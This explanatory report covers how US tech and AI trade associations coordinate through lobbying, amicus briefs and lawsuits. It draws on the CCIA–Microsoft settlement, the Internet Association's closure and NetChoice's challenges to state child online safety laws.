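# How AI industry trade associations coordinate in courts, amicus briefs and lobbying

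## What tech trade associations are and how they speak for AI companies

AI companies in the United States do much of their political and legal work through trade associations. A trade association is a membership body, usually funded by company dues, that represents an industry before lawmakers, regulators and courts. Members include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI), which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, also belong to several associations. In the past few years, associations have filed briefs on Anthropic's side in two lawsuits, asked Congress to override state AI rules and fought controls on chip exports.

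### Money and governance

Most American trade associations are nonprofits under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues. They pay no income tax on dues, can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, and cannot distribute profits to members. Dues commonly rise with a company's size, so a few large firms can supply much of the budget. Anyone can inspect an association's annual tax return, such as BSA's *Form 990*, but the return does not have to name the companies that fund the association.

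The largest AI developers set up the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member firms fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees its executive director. TechNet, a network of technology executives, lists Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, and Amazon's, David Zapolsky, on its Executive Council, alongside executives from smaller firms such as Box and Etsy.

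Chamber of Progress, a center-left tech coalition, says in its National Law Review profile that its corporate partners have no vote on or veto over its positions, but a partner that dislikes a position can still stop paying.

### How members arrive at one position

Typically an association's staff draft a position, a committee of members' lobbyists, lawyers and engineers comments on it, and the board settles whatever the committee could not. Lang (2023), testifying for the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) before a House committee, described one such committee, the AI Futures Initiative, as a group of technical and policy experts from member companies. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) recruits companies by telling them that members "help direct" its policy agenda.

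Trade associations tend to take positions that every member can accept. A July 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee from BSA (2026), the business software lobby, is a fair example. BSA conceded only that safety rules for frontier models "may be appropriate", and proposed limits on them. It said the rules should cover expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks, and should apply only to models that meet both a high threshold of computing power and a test of capabilities. Developers would report a narrow set of incidents, such as theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), to a single national body. Most of BSA's members sell business software and would never cross those thresholds, so the rules would not apply to them. The proposal also suits OpenAI and Microsoft, the members most likely to cross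 the thresholds, because it would give them few duties.

A trade association can claim consensus even when a member disagrees. In a letter opposing several chip-control proposals, ITI (2025) called itself "a consensus-driven organization" and said the letter gave its members' collective opinions, not the position of any one company. A year later, ITI urged Congress to drop three export-control bills from the annual defense bill. Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) reported that Anthropic supported all three bills and resigned from ITI. ITI's spokesperson responded that the bills faced a "broad consensus position" among members. As the lone dissenter, Anthropic could not stop ITI's request and could only accept it or leave.

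Most companies that disagree with their trade association stay in it. *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (Meager, 2024) describes this pattern in another field, where companies kept their memberships even as their associations' positions on climate disclosure and clean-energy law diverged from their own. Membership is therefore weak evidence of what a company thinks about any single issue, and resignation is much stronger evidence.

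### The main bodies

The table shows which of eight companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceXAI) belong to each of thirteen associations. It includes only memberships that a document confirms. BSA and the Frontier Model Forum publish full member lists, so a company missing from those two rows was not a member on the date given. A company missing from any other row may still be a member.

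The names of NetChoice's members come from a court declaration by its general counsel, Bartlett Cleland, in a challenge to a California law on minors and social media. TechNet announced separately that Anthropic and OpenAI had joined. The evidence that Meta belongs to TechNet is older and comes from a January 2022 membership page, which *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024) by the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, cites. Axios named Google, OpenAI and Nvidia as ITI members, and Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) added Amazon. The Chamber of Progress row draws on the Tech Oversight Project's *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023), which names three of the Chamber's founders, and on press reports quoted by the copyright blogger Currier. The six names in the last row come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page.

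| Association | Founded | Purpose | Confirmed members among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA (Computer & Communications Industry Association) | 1972 | Lobbying, lawsuits and research for technology and communications firms | Not established |
| NetChoice | 2001 | Free enterprise and free expression online; often sues states | Amazon, Google, Meta |
| TechNet | 1997 | Network of technology executives; federal and state lobbying, litigation | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI; Meta (2022) |
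| ITI | 1916 | Hardware, software, chip and AI companies; about 80 members | Amazon, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI (2026); Anthropic left in September 2026 |
| SIIA | 1999, by merger | Software and digital information; nearly 400 members in 2024 | Not established |
| BSA (Business Software Alliance) | 1988 | Business software | Microsoft, OpenAI (full list, July 2026) |
| Consumer Technology Association | 1924 | Consumer electronics and technology | Not established |
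| Chamber of Progress | 2021 | Center-left tech policy coalition | Amazon, Google and Meta as founders; Nvidia as a funder |
| Engine | 2011 | Policy advocacy for startups | Not established |
| ACT (The App Association) | 1998 | App developers and small software firms | Not established |
| AI Progress | Not established | Joins industry court briefs on AI | Not established |
| US Chamber of Commerce | 1912 | Business in general | Not established |
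| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Safety and security of frontier AI; does not lobby | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (full list, June 2025) |

No document places SpaceXAI in any of the thirteen associations, while Amazon appears in five rows and OpenAI in four. When associations with overlapping members sign the same paper, their signatures can make support look broader than it is. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, was suing Amazon. CCIA's *Brief Amici Curiae* (2023), which NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also signed, urged the court to dismiss the case. Amazon is a member of NetChoice and helped to found Chamber of Progress.

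### Joining a case, bringing a case, lobbying

An amicus brief, or "friend of the court" brief, is filed by someone who is not a party to the case, called an amicus (plural amici). An amicus cannot call witnesses, settle or appeal. It can tell judges how a ruling would affect people outside the case, but the judges may ignore it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case over AI training, the trial judge let a large class of rights holders sue together. TechNet led a brief to the appeals court with AI Progress, CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association and Engine, arguing that class actions of this kind deprive AI companies of the chance to defend themselves and will discourage investment. Anthropic could make the first argument itself, but the second, about the whole industry, sounds less self-interested coming from an association. In 2026 CCIA, ITI, SIIA and TechNet filed a joint brief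 in Anthropic's suit against the Department of War, which had labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

An association can also sue in its own name on behalf of its members, without the members being parties, under a rule called associational standing. A lawsuit can achieve more than an amicus brief because a judge can stop a state from enforcing a law, sometimes before the law takes effect. According to NetChoice's *About Us* page, it won an injunction against a Maine law that restricted how minors could use online services, and Maine repealed the law in 2010. NetChoice later sued six states over internet sales taxes and, with CCIA, challenged Florida's and Texas's laws on how platforms moderate content. CCIA and TechNet both run litigation centers that bring such cases, and TechNet's also intervenes in lawsuits to defend laws it likes. These suits need a legal defect to succeed, because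 a court can strike down a statute that violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, but not one that is merely expensive.

Associations lobby by writing to committees, testifying, suggesting amendments and endorsing bills. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, spoke to the Senate Banking Committee for ITI's 80 companies at a hearing on AI. Lobbyists can try to change a rule while it is still a draft, and can ask for things that no court could order. For example, ITI's 2025 letter opposed new chip controls but supported a $122 million budget increase for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the existing ones. Companies also lobby heavily themselves. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), and Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI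 labs talk antitrust*, put Meta's spending at $5.9 million in a single quarter.

Companies with their own lobbyists and lawyers still pay associations to speak for them, partly to share costs and partly because a senator may listen more readily to 80 employers than to one. Critics stress that associations can also conceal a company's role. Accountable Tech's *Interested Parties Memorandum* (2024), addressed to progressive campaigners, accused large platforms of using NetChoice to attack popular laws and "protect their brands from backlash". The Tech Oversight Project, citing *Wired*, called TechNet a "political shield" for its members. Both groups campaign against the companies they describe, and the charge fits some episodes better than others. Meta and Microsoft, for example, openly put their own names on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI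 Framework*, alongside ITI, NetChoice, SIIA and TechNet.

Speaking through a trade association can also protect a company from government retaliation. When the Pentagon was considering the supply-chain label, ITI wrote a letter objecting to it. Reuters noted that the letter did not name Anthropic. Amazon and Nvidia, both ITI members and Anthropic investors, could therefore object to a powerful customer's action without signing anything. But companies that speak through an association give up control over the message, as Anthropic found six months later when ITI lobbied against bills it wanted.

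### Why competitors may petition together

US antitrust law bars rivals from agreeing on prices or output, but it generally lets them agree on what to ask the government for, under a rule that lawyers call the Noerr-Pennington doctrine after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, from 1961, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, does not apply to joint efforts to persuade lawmakers, even when the aim is to damage a competitor. In the 1965 *Pennington* case, the Court also protected lobbying by large coal companies and a miners' union, which had pressed the Labor Secretary for a minimum wage that smaller mines would struggle to pay. In 1972 the Court extended the rule to petitions before agencies and courts, which is why competitors can also back a lawsuit together.

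The protection does not cover sham petitions, which serve only to harass a competitor through the process itself. In 1993 the Court made a sham hard to prove in lawsuits. The case must be so baseless that no reasonable litigant could expect to win, and the plaintiff must also have cared more about burdening the competitor with litigation than about the verdict. The protection also usually does not cover pressure on private bodies. In 1988 the Court refused immunity to a maker of steel conduit, the pipe that carries electrical wiring. The company and its allies had packed a private association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a model electrical code. State and local governments routinely adopted that code as law, but the Court still treated the vote as ordinary conduct among competitors.

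AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption (a statute that shields specified cooperation between competitors from competition law) so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The doctrine protects that request because it is petitioning. It would not protect an agreement to slow down without such a statute, which is what four developers are accused of making in a lawsuit described in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Much cooperation falls between these two cases. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to tell one another about threats and flaws in their models, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. Because they were not petitioning anyone, the agreement's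 legality depends on ordinary antitrust analysis. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that such analysis leaves considerable room for collective safety work, through several existing avenues with varying degrees of protection.

### Safety commitments and legal safety duties

When an association wins or loses, the result can change developers' safety commitments, their legal safety duties, or both. A safety commitment is a promise a developer makes about limiting risk, such as a published safety framework, a restriction on use, or a pledge to test or delay. A legal safety duty is a safety requirement that the law imposes.

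To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm must publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of its models, and must show that its safety reviews can lead it to delay or suspend a release. No regulator checks that members meet these conditions. A member that weakened its guidelines would risk its reputation and perhaps its membership. Officials can also sometimes treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a similar document, called a safety framework. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

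Associations mostly contest AI companies' legal duties, and winning need not change the companies' own commitments. BSA's letter asked Congress for narrow federal safety rules and for preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law on the same subject. If Congress agreed, a developer could have fewer legal duties without changing its published framework. In the Department of War case, the associations supported Anthropic, whose dispute with the government began over its own commitment to restrict military use of its models.

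## Earlier tech groups: CCIA's Microsoft settlement and the end of the Internet Association

Tech associations struggled with conflicting interests long before AI became a political issue. CCIA fought Microsoft in court for years, but in 2004 it dropped its cases, accepted a payment from Microsoft and admitted it as a member. The Internet Association represented Google, Facebook, Amazon and dozens of smaller companies. It closed in 2021, after Microsoft left and the other large members declined to make up the lost money. Both disputes were about competition and platform law, but the companies faced a choice much like Anthropic's later one at ITI.

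### CCIA and Microsoft

In 1998 the US Justice Department sued Microsoft, accusing it of illegally protecting its monopoly in personal computer operating systems. CCIA filed an amicus brief supporting the government. Its members included several of Microsoft's rivals but not Microsoft, so it could attack the company without offending the members who funded it. MCPmag's *Industry Group Opposes Class Action Settlement* (2001) listed Oracle, Sun Microsystems, AOL, AT&T, Yahoo, Hitachi, Amdahl and Fujitsu among CCIA's major members. In 2001 CCIA's president, Ed Black, described Microsoft's behavior as "consistently, constantly illegal", according to The Register (2004).

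CCIA kept fighting Microsoft after the Justice Department agreed to settle. CCIA (2002) called the agreement a "sham settlement", and its lawyer, Falk (2002), sent the department formal objections with a declaration by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Jason Furman. A judge approved the settlement in November 2002. CCIA appealed alongside SIIA and the state of Massachusetts, an appeal that Mark (2003) described as the critics' last stand. They lost 6–0 in June 2004 (Directions on Microsoft, 2004). In Europe, CCIA had also complained to the European Commission about Windows XP and was supporting the Commission against Microsoft's appeal of a separate antitrust decision.

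On November 8, 2004, Microsoft and CCIA announced a settlement in a joint statement published by Microsoft (2004). Microsoft agreed to join CCIA, compensate it for legal costs and help pay for new policy work. CCIA agreed not to ask the Supreme Court to hear its case, to withdraw its complaint about Windows XP and to leave the European appeal. Massachusetts did not plan to go to the Supreme Court either, so the American case ended with nobody seeking a stricter judgment, though the existing one still bound Microsoft.

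Neither side disclosed the sums. Later that month the *Financial Times*, citing confidential documents, reported that Microsoft had paid $19.75 million and that $9.75 million of it went to Black. According to IT World Canada, which summarized that report, CCIA's board approved Black's payment as a one-time bonus, along with a salary of $500,000 a year for three years. He had previously earned $159,000 a year, according to techpartner.news' *US$10 million in bonus money for Microsoft critic*.

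The other press accounts of the $9.75 million appear to rest on the same *Financial Times* story. The Mail & Guardian contradicted it, citing industry sources in Brussels who said Black received about $2 million. Microsoft said only that it had paid CCIA, as an organization, to reimburse legal and related spending. Black would not discuss the figures. The *Financial Times* figure is better supported because it comes from documents, though nobody involved confirmed it.

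Nokia is the only company that press reports name as leaving over the deal. Its spokeswoman said that the "settlement content and process were inappropriate". Tech Monitor found the logos of Oracle, Red Hat and Sun still on CCIA's website after Nokia's had gone. Other members may have objected privately, but they had less reason to leave than CCIA's years of hostility to Microsoft would suggest, because companies that had settled their own claims were unlikely to insist that CCIA continue its case. Sun and AOL's parent company, Time Warner, had already settled with Microsoft. Novell, another long-standing opponent, settled for $536 million on the day of the CCIA announcement. That brought the total Microsoft had spent persuading rivals to drop lawsuits to roughly $3 billion, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Moves Closer to Wiping Its Antitrust Slate Clean*.

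Black said CCIA could not take back what it had said about Microsoft and was moving on for pragmatic reasons. In the joint statement, CCIA and Microsoft, its new member, listed broadband, spam, immigration and export controls among the subjects on which they would now cooperate.

### The rise of the Internet Association

The Internet Association launched in September 2012, a few months after internet companies and their users had defeated two bills against online piracy, SOPA and PIPA. Its 14 founding members were Amazon, AOL, eBay, Expedia, Facebook, Google, IAC, LinkedIn, Monster Worldwide, Rackspace, Salesforce, TripAdvisor, Yahoo and Zynga. Its declared aims were to protect internet freedom, foster innovation and economic growth, and empower users. Mitchell (2012), in *New Internet lobbying group takes on Big Media*, identified intellectual property as the group's main concern and noted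 that Apple and Microsoft were absent.

By September 2015 the Internet Association had 35 members, including Airbnb, Netflix, Twitter and Uber, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael M. Beckerman Biography* (2015). Microsoft joined later. Michael Beckerman, the association's first chief executive, said in Bloomberg Law's *Promoting Innovation, Defending Critical Online Policies* that limiting membership to internet companies let it go deeper into policy than broader tech associations could. But internet companies could still be in conflict with each other. Yelp, which joined after Google, complained for years to American and European regulators that Google favored its own services in search results.

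Money grew with membership until 2019. The figures below come from the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Internet Association*.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1.2 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| 2015 | $4.6 million | $4.2 million | $1.3 million |
| 2018 | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | $3.4 million |
| 2019 | $10.3 million | $10.3 million | $3.4 million |
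| 2020 | $9.7 million | $9.0 million | $4.1 million |
| 2021 | $9.2 million | $11.7 million | $1.6 million |
| 2022 | $0.8 million | $2.4 million | $0 |

The association's budget was small for the companies behind it. Axios' *The fractured tech lobby's uphill battles* (2021) reported that it collected a little over $9 million in dues in 2019, while the cable industry's association collected $63 million.

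### How disagreement led to closure

The association depended on a few large members for money. Its biggest members paid between $800,000 and $1 million a year, according to a Politico report summarized in *Internet Association in disarray* (Williams, 2021). Five companies paying at that rate would have supplied 41% to 51% of the association's 2020 revenue, though the actual share is not public. Large members probably had more formal power too. The association had full and associate members, and only full members could appoint a director, according to the 2020 return reproduced in Siviq's *The Internet Association*. The board had 17 directors and the association about 40 members, so more than half of the members probably had no seat.

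This structure worked while members wanted the same things, but they disagreed on antitrust. Bloomberg's *Tech loses once powerful lobbying group amid industry divisions* (2021) reported that Amazon and Google faced investigations, while Yelp and TripAdvisor wanted regulators to act against Google, and Spotify supported bills aimed at Amazon, Google and Facebook. The association's spokesperson, Noah Theran, said in *Internal divides cloud tech industry's antitrust defense*, an article carried by Workplace Fairness, that the group operated on consensus and so did "not engage on competition policy". Any sizable bloc of members could therefore stop the association from taking a position, and by 2021 antitrust was the most important issue in Washington for many of them.

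The association once took a side in a dispute among its members, and that also went badly. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 2018 Congress was considering FOSTA, which would let some sex-trafficking victims sue sites that knowingly facilitated prostitution. MediaPost's *Silicon Valley Lobbying Group Internet Association To Shut Down* recounts that most internet companies opposed the bill but Facebook supported it, and the association abruptly endorsed it. Two of the association's executives defended the endorsement as a way to prevent something worse. Congressional staff disputed that, according to Techdirt's *The Internet Industry's Most High Profile, But Least Successful, Trade Group Dissolves*. The article is hostile to the association, which the blog had followed from the start.

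Smaller members were furious, and some organized elsewhere. In 2020, eBay, Etsy, Pinterest, Reddit, TripAdvisor and others formed a coalition called Internet Works to defend Section 230, as Techdirt's *Coalition Of Internet Companies Who Are Decidedly Not 'Big Tech'* (2020) reported. Seven of its 16 members had been in the Internet Association in 2015. Internet Works became a trade association in 2024, according to Axios' *Not Big Tech steps up in Washington* (2024). Its treasurer, Caitlin Brosseau of TripAdvisor, had sat on the Internet Association's last board.

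By then, membership was worth less to the largest companies, which could not get help with antitrust, and to smaller ones, which could not rely on the association to defend Section 230. Companies with money lobbied for themselves. Emily Birnbaum, the Politico reporter who broke the news of the closure, said in Marketplace's *Is Big Tech too big to work together?* (2021) that Facebook had spent $19.7 million and Amazon $17.9 million on lobbying the year before. Each sum is roughly twice the association's entire revenue. The association kept working on issues where its members still agreed. In 2021 it joined a challenge to Maryland's tax on digital advertising and filed an amicus brief against Florida's law on content moderation.

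Yelp left the Internet Association in 2019, after the association's leadership rejected a proposal by Yelp's policy chief, Luther Lowe, to expel every company worth more than $500 billion. In November 2021 Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported that Microsoft and Uber were leaving. Microsoft said that it periodically reviewed whether its memberships matched its policy agenda, while the association said that the decision was about time and resources. Barry Lynn, who ran an anti-monopoly campaign group, told the *Financial Times* that Microsoft did not want to be associated with Google, Facebook and Amazon, as quoted in Slashdot's *Big Tech Split Leads To Demise of Internet Association*. Lynn was guessing at Microsoft's motives, but his explanation is consistent with what its president, Brad Smith, wrote to staff in June 2021. Smith said that Microsoft would focus more on adapting to regulation than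 on fighting it, according to Silicon UK's *Internet Association To Break Up Amidst Tech Industry Tensions*.

On December 15, 2021, the board voted to close the association by the end of the year. Axios' *Internet Association, once a top tech lobby, to fold* quoted a person familiar with the decision who said that Microsoft's exit had caused a financial crisis. But if Microsoft paid the top rate, it supplied only about a tenth of the revenue, and an association can survive that loss if its remaining members want it to. Birnbaum reported that the association asked the members that paid the most for more money, and that they refused because it was no longer valuable to them. Their refusal explains the closure better than Microsoft's exit does, though the exit determined the timing.

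### Other explanations

Some accounts blame the association's leaders. Beckerman left for TikTok in early 2020, and the board took about a year to appoint a successor, Dane Snowden, who came from a cable lobbying group. At least eight people told Politico that Snowden's management style was "disrespectful", and one former employee said everyone was looking for another job. Snowden replied that leadership changes are never easy and the association was growing.

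Bad management probably made the association easier to shut down, but the leadership troubles came too late to explain why members had fallen out. The quarrel over FOSTA and the departure of Yelp both happened earlier, under Beckerman. In 2020, with an interim chief executive, revenue fell by only 5% and the association ran a surplus. Expenses rose 30% in 2021, Snowden's first year, and used up more than half of the association's reserves, although some of that may have been the cost of closing.

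The association's influence was also fading. In January 2021 a congressional aide told Axios that anyone who wanted to get something done called the companies directly. The board consisted mostly of companies' lobbyists rather than their executives, which made it harder for the association to speak with authority. Axios attributed part of the decline to the association's silence on antitrust, which resulted from disagreement among its members. The largest members had not given up on trade associations, and three of them helped to found Chamber of Progress in the year the Internet Association closed.

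Conflict among members remains the best single explanation for the Internet Association's end. Techdirt blamed a lack of principles, which left the association with nothing to fight for when its members disagreed. CCIA, NetChoice and others, it said, stood for something. This is partly right, since a settled position gives companies a clear reason to join an association or stay away. But CCIA is a weak example, because in 2004 it dropped its best-known campaign in return for money. Associations find it harder to keep a principle when an important member or prospective member is paying them to abandon it.

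### What this suggests about AI safety

If the same pressures operate on associations that represent AI companies, several things should follow, and the later cases can test them.

When large members disagree about a safety rule, their association is likely to say nothing or ask for something so mild that nobody objects. It is likely to be much more active on subjects where its members' interests coincide, such as copyright or conflicting state laws. A lone dissenter probably isn't enough to keep an association quiet. The Internet Association fell silent on antitrust because members that paid large dues were on one side of the debate and several smaller members were on the other. At ITI, Anthropic was the only dissenter on the chip bills.

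When an association takes sides, its position is likely to follow the members that pay the most, as the FOSTA endorsement seems to have followed Facebook. Dues are seldom public, so the practical test is to compare the association's position with what its largest members say under their own names. Companies on the losing side are likely to speak for themselves, leave, or set up a rival body, as the members of Internet Works did.

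A resignation should threaten an association only if it depends on a few funders and the others won't make up the lost money. ITI could afford to lose Anthropic, but the much smaller Frontier Model Forum looks far more vulnerable to a resignation.

The CCIA settlement suggests that an association that campaigns for stricter rules but accepts a frontier developer as a major funder will probably soften its demands on that developer, even if it never formally withdraws them.

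The clearest evidence against this would be an association that publicly supported a new legal safety duty over the objections of one of its highest-paying members, without later dropping the position or losing that member.

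## NetChoice and lawsuits brought in an association's own name

An association's members can agree on a lawsuit more easily than on the policy questions that kept the Internet Association silent, because companies that dislike a state's rule for different reasons need only agree that it is unlawful. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, specializes in such suits. Nearly 20 states have passed child online privacy and safety laws since 2022, and Bloomberg Law's *Child Online Safety Laws* (2026) identified NetChoice as the main driver of litigation over them. The suits concern social media rather than AI, but they are the best available test of whether an association can stop a state safety law in court.

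### The Hunt test

An association that sues for its members has usually suffered no harm itself, so a federal court must first decide whether it may sue. Under *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), it may do so if its members could have sued in their own right, the interests at stake are germane to its purpose, and neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part. In that case, the Supreme Court let a Washington commission that promoted the state's apples challenge a North Carolina rule that barred closed crates of apples from showing any grade except the federal one. The rule hurt Washington growers, who advertised their own state's grades.

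*NetChoice v. Griffin* shows how the test works. In 2023 Arkansas passed the Social Media Safety Act, which requires platforms to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor can open an account. Federal trial judge Timothy Brooks blocked the Act that August and, according to NetChoice's page on the case, blocked it permanently on March 31, 2025. Arkansas has since amended the Act and appealed to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

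NetChoice's members could clearly have sued on their own. TechNet (2026), an amicus brief that CCIA and SIIA also signed, quoted Brooks's finding that members would have to pay for an age-verification system, shut Arkansans out or face penalties. Any of these is an injury, and both sides agreed that the original Act covered Facebook and Instagram. The suit is also germane to NetChoice's purpose of promoting online commerce and speech. Individual members did not need to take part because NetChoice asked for an injunction, which helps them all alike, rather than damages, which each company would have had to prove separately.

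Arkansas mostly objects instead that NetChoice's free-speech claim rests largely on the rights of people who use its members' sites but do not belong to NetChoice. A litigant can normally assert only its own rights, but courts make an exception when it has a close relationship with the people whose rights are at stake and something hinders them from suing for themselves. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Defendant-Appellant's Opening Brief* (2025) accuses NetChoice of stacking this exception on top of associational standing, which the state calls constitutionally shaky in any case. It also argues that members profit from children's use of their sites and so cannot speak for those children. Among its examples is a provision that lets users claim damages when a company keeps their identifying information, and Arkansas asks how NetChoice's challenge to that provision helps users.

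NetChoice (2026) replied that Arkansas does not dispute its standing to sue for its members, and that its claims rest on members' own right to distribute speech as well as on users' rights. NetChoice and its allies also cite a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court let booksellers' associations assert readers' rights. TechNet added that users who want to stay anonymous would have to identify themselves to sue. That is a fair point about adults, but Arkansas noted that minors have already sued over similar laws. The state's example about damages is also a good one, because platforms and users share an interest in open access but not in what happens to a user's identity documents.

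Other appeals courts have reached different conclusions. The Fifth Circuit let NetChoice assert users' rights in a Mississippi case. In a California case, the Ninth Circuit allowed this only when NetChoice challenges a law as a whole. In January 2026, NetChoice told the Eighth Circuit that every court to consider Arkansas's argument in a case like this had rejected it. That stopped being true in June, when Judge Eric Clay wrote in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) that NetChoice could not represent child users against an Ohio law. According to Internet Cases, he reasoned that companies' interest in maximizing minors' engagement conflicts with minors' welfare.

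CCIA, TechNet and SIIA filed in the Arkansas case partly to protect themselves, since a broad ruling against NetChoice would limit every association that sues this way. "We will fight to maintain our right to sue," said Stephanie Joyce, CCIA's litigation director (CCIA, 2026). Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia backed Arkansas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Gets Support of 33 States in Social Media Age-Check Row* (2025). The Eighth Circuit had not ruled by August 2026.

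### NetChoice's record

Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (November 2025) counted "dozens of cases" in NetChoice's campaign. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Minnesota on April 29, cites ten rulings since 2024 that blocked laws in eight states: three in Arkansas and one each in Colorado, Georgia, Louisiana, Ohio, Texas, Utah and Virginia. NetChoice chose the list to persuade a judge, so it leaves out the defeats. Within six months, appeals courts had reversed the Georgia and Ohio rulings and upheld the one in Texas.

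The table covers thirteen of the laws NetChoice has challenged, sometimes with CCIA. The Georgia result comes from Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026), the Florida one from Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*, and the Tennessee one from MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026). The Texas and Ohio entries also draw on NetChoice's *Litigation Center*.

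| Law | Latest known ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas: age checks and parental consent | Trial court, March 2025 | Blocked; state appealing |
| Arkansas: ban on features known to cause harm | Trial court, December 2025 | Blocked; state appealing |
| Arkansas: liability for addictive practices | Trial court, April 2026 | Blocked for NetChoice members; state appealing |
| Colorado: health warnings for minors | Trial court, November 2025 | Blocked; state appealing |
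| Louisiana: limits on minors' access | Trial court, 2025 | Blocked; state appealing |
| Texas: duties toward minors (HB 18) | Fifth Circuit, July 2026 | Central requirement stays blocked |
| Tennessee: parental consent under 18 | Sixth Circuit, August 2026 | Trial court's refusal to block the law thrown out |
| California: design code for children's services | Ninth Circuit, March 2026 | Injunction partly lifted |
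| California: personalized feeds for minors | Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | Feed rules survive; limit on showing "like" counts blocked |
| Ohio: parental consent under 16 | Sixth Circuit, June 2026 | State won; ruling on hold for the Supreme Court |
| Mississippi: age checks and parental consent | Supreme Court, August 2025 | Enforceable while the case continues |
| Florida: limits on children's accounts | Eleventh Circuit, October 2026 | Enforceable |
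| Georgia: limits on under-16s | Eleventh Circuit, October 2026 | State won |

Trial courts blocked all five laws that no higher court has yet ruled on. NetChoice came out clearly ahead in only two of the other eight cases, those in Texas and Tennessee. It wins often in trial courts, but less often on appeal. In July 2026, Calvert's *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* called the Ohio ruling "an unusual setback" for NetChoice, though it looked less unusual after October.

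An injunction can help companies a lot even if a court later lifts it. Arkansas has been unable to enforce its 2023 Act against them for more than three years. The Supreme Court may also reverse some of NetChoice's losses. When it let Mississippi enforce its law, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was "likely unconstitutional".

The cases over warning labels are the closest to a dispute about AI disclosure, because they concern whether a state can make a company publish information against its will. Colorado required platforms to tell minors about the health effects of using them. Judge William Martínez found that this probably violated the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). Minnesota's law goes further, requiring platforms to show users of any age a warning from a state-approved list on every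 visit. Users cannot permanently turn it off. NetChoice argues that this forces companies to voice the state's opinion and restricts what they can say in reply. The law was due to take effect on July 1, 2026, and the two sides were still fighting over it that month, as Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group* reported. In November NetChoice sued New York over a similar law, which Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, described as turning websites into the state's "mouthpieces".

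### Why companies let an association sue

One reason for an association to sue in its own name is cost. A single suit can test a law for every member at once, whereas separate suits would, in TechNet's words, "increase costs, delay resolution, and invite inconsistent judgments". When Meta, TikTok and Google sued California separately, they hired three law firms, which made many of the same arguments.

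Associations also sue in their own name to protect members from government retaliation, which was a reason for ITI's letter to the Pentagon as well. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) cited this reason in supporting NetChoice against Louisiana. The protection is only partial in a lawsuit, because an association has to show that particular members could have sued. NetChoice's Minnesota complaint names ten members that the law covers, including Meta, Reddit, Snap, TikTok, X and YouTube, so anyone who reads it can see who benefits, although the headlines refer to NetChoice.

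An association is also well placed to bring an early facial challenge, in which it asks a court to strike down a law in all or most of its uses, often before the law takes effect. An as-applied challenge concerns only whether a state can enforce the law against one company in particular circumstances. In facial challenges, NetChoice used to be able to argue mainly about a law's text and say little about what each member's service does.

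NetChoice's lawsuits also give companies a reason to pay its dues. NetChoice told the Eighth Circuit that the Arkansas injunction is best read as protecting only its members, and the April 2026 order against another Arkansas law covers only them, according to Mealey's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors' Social Media Access Law* (2026). A platform that has not joined can still face enforcement until an appeals court settles the question for everyone.

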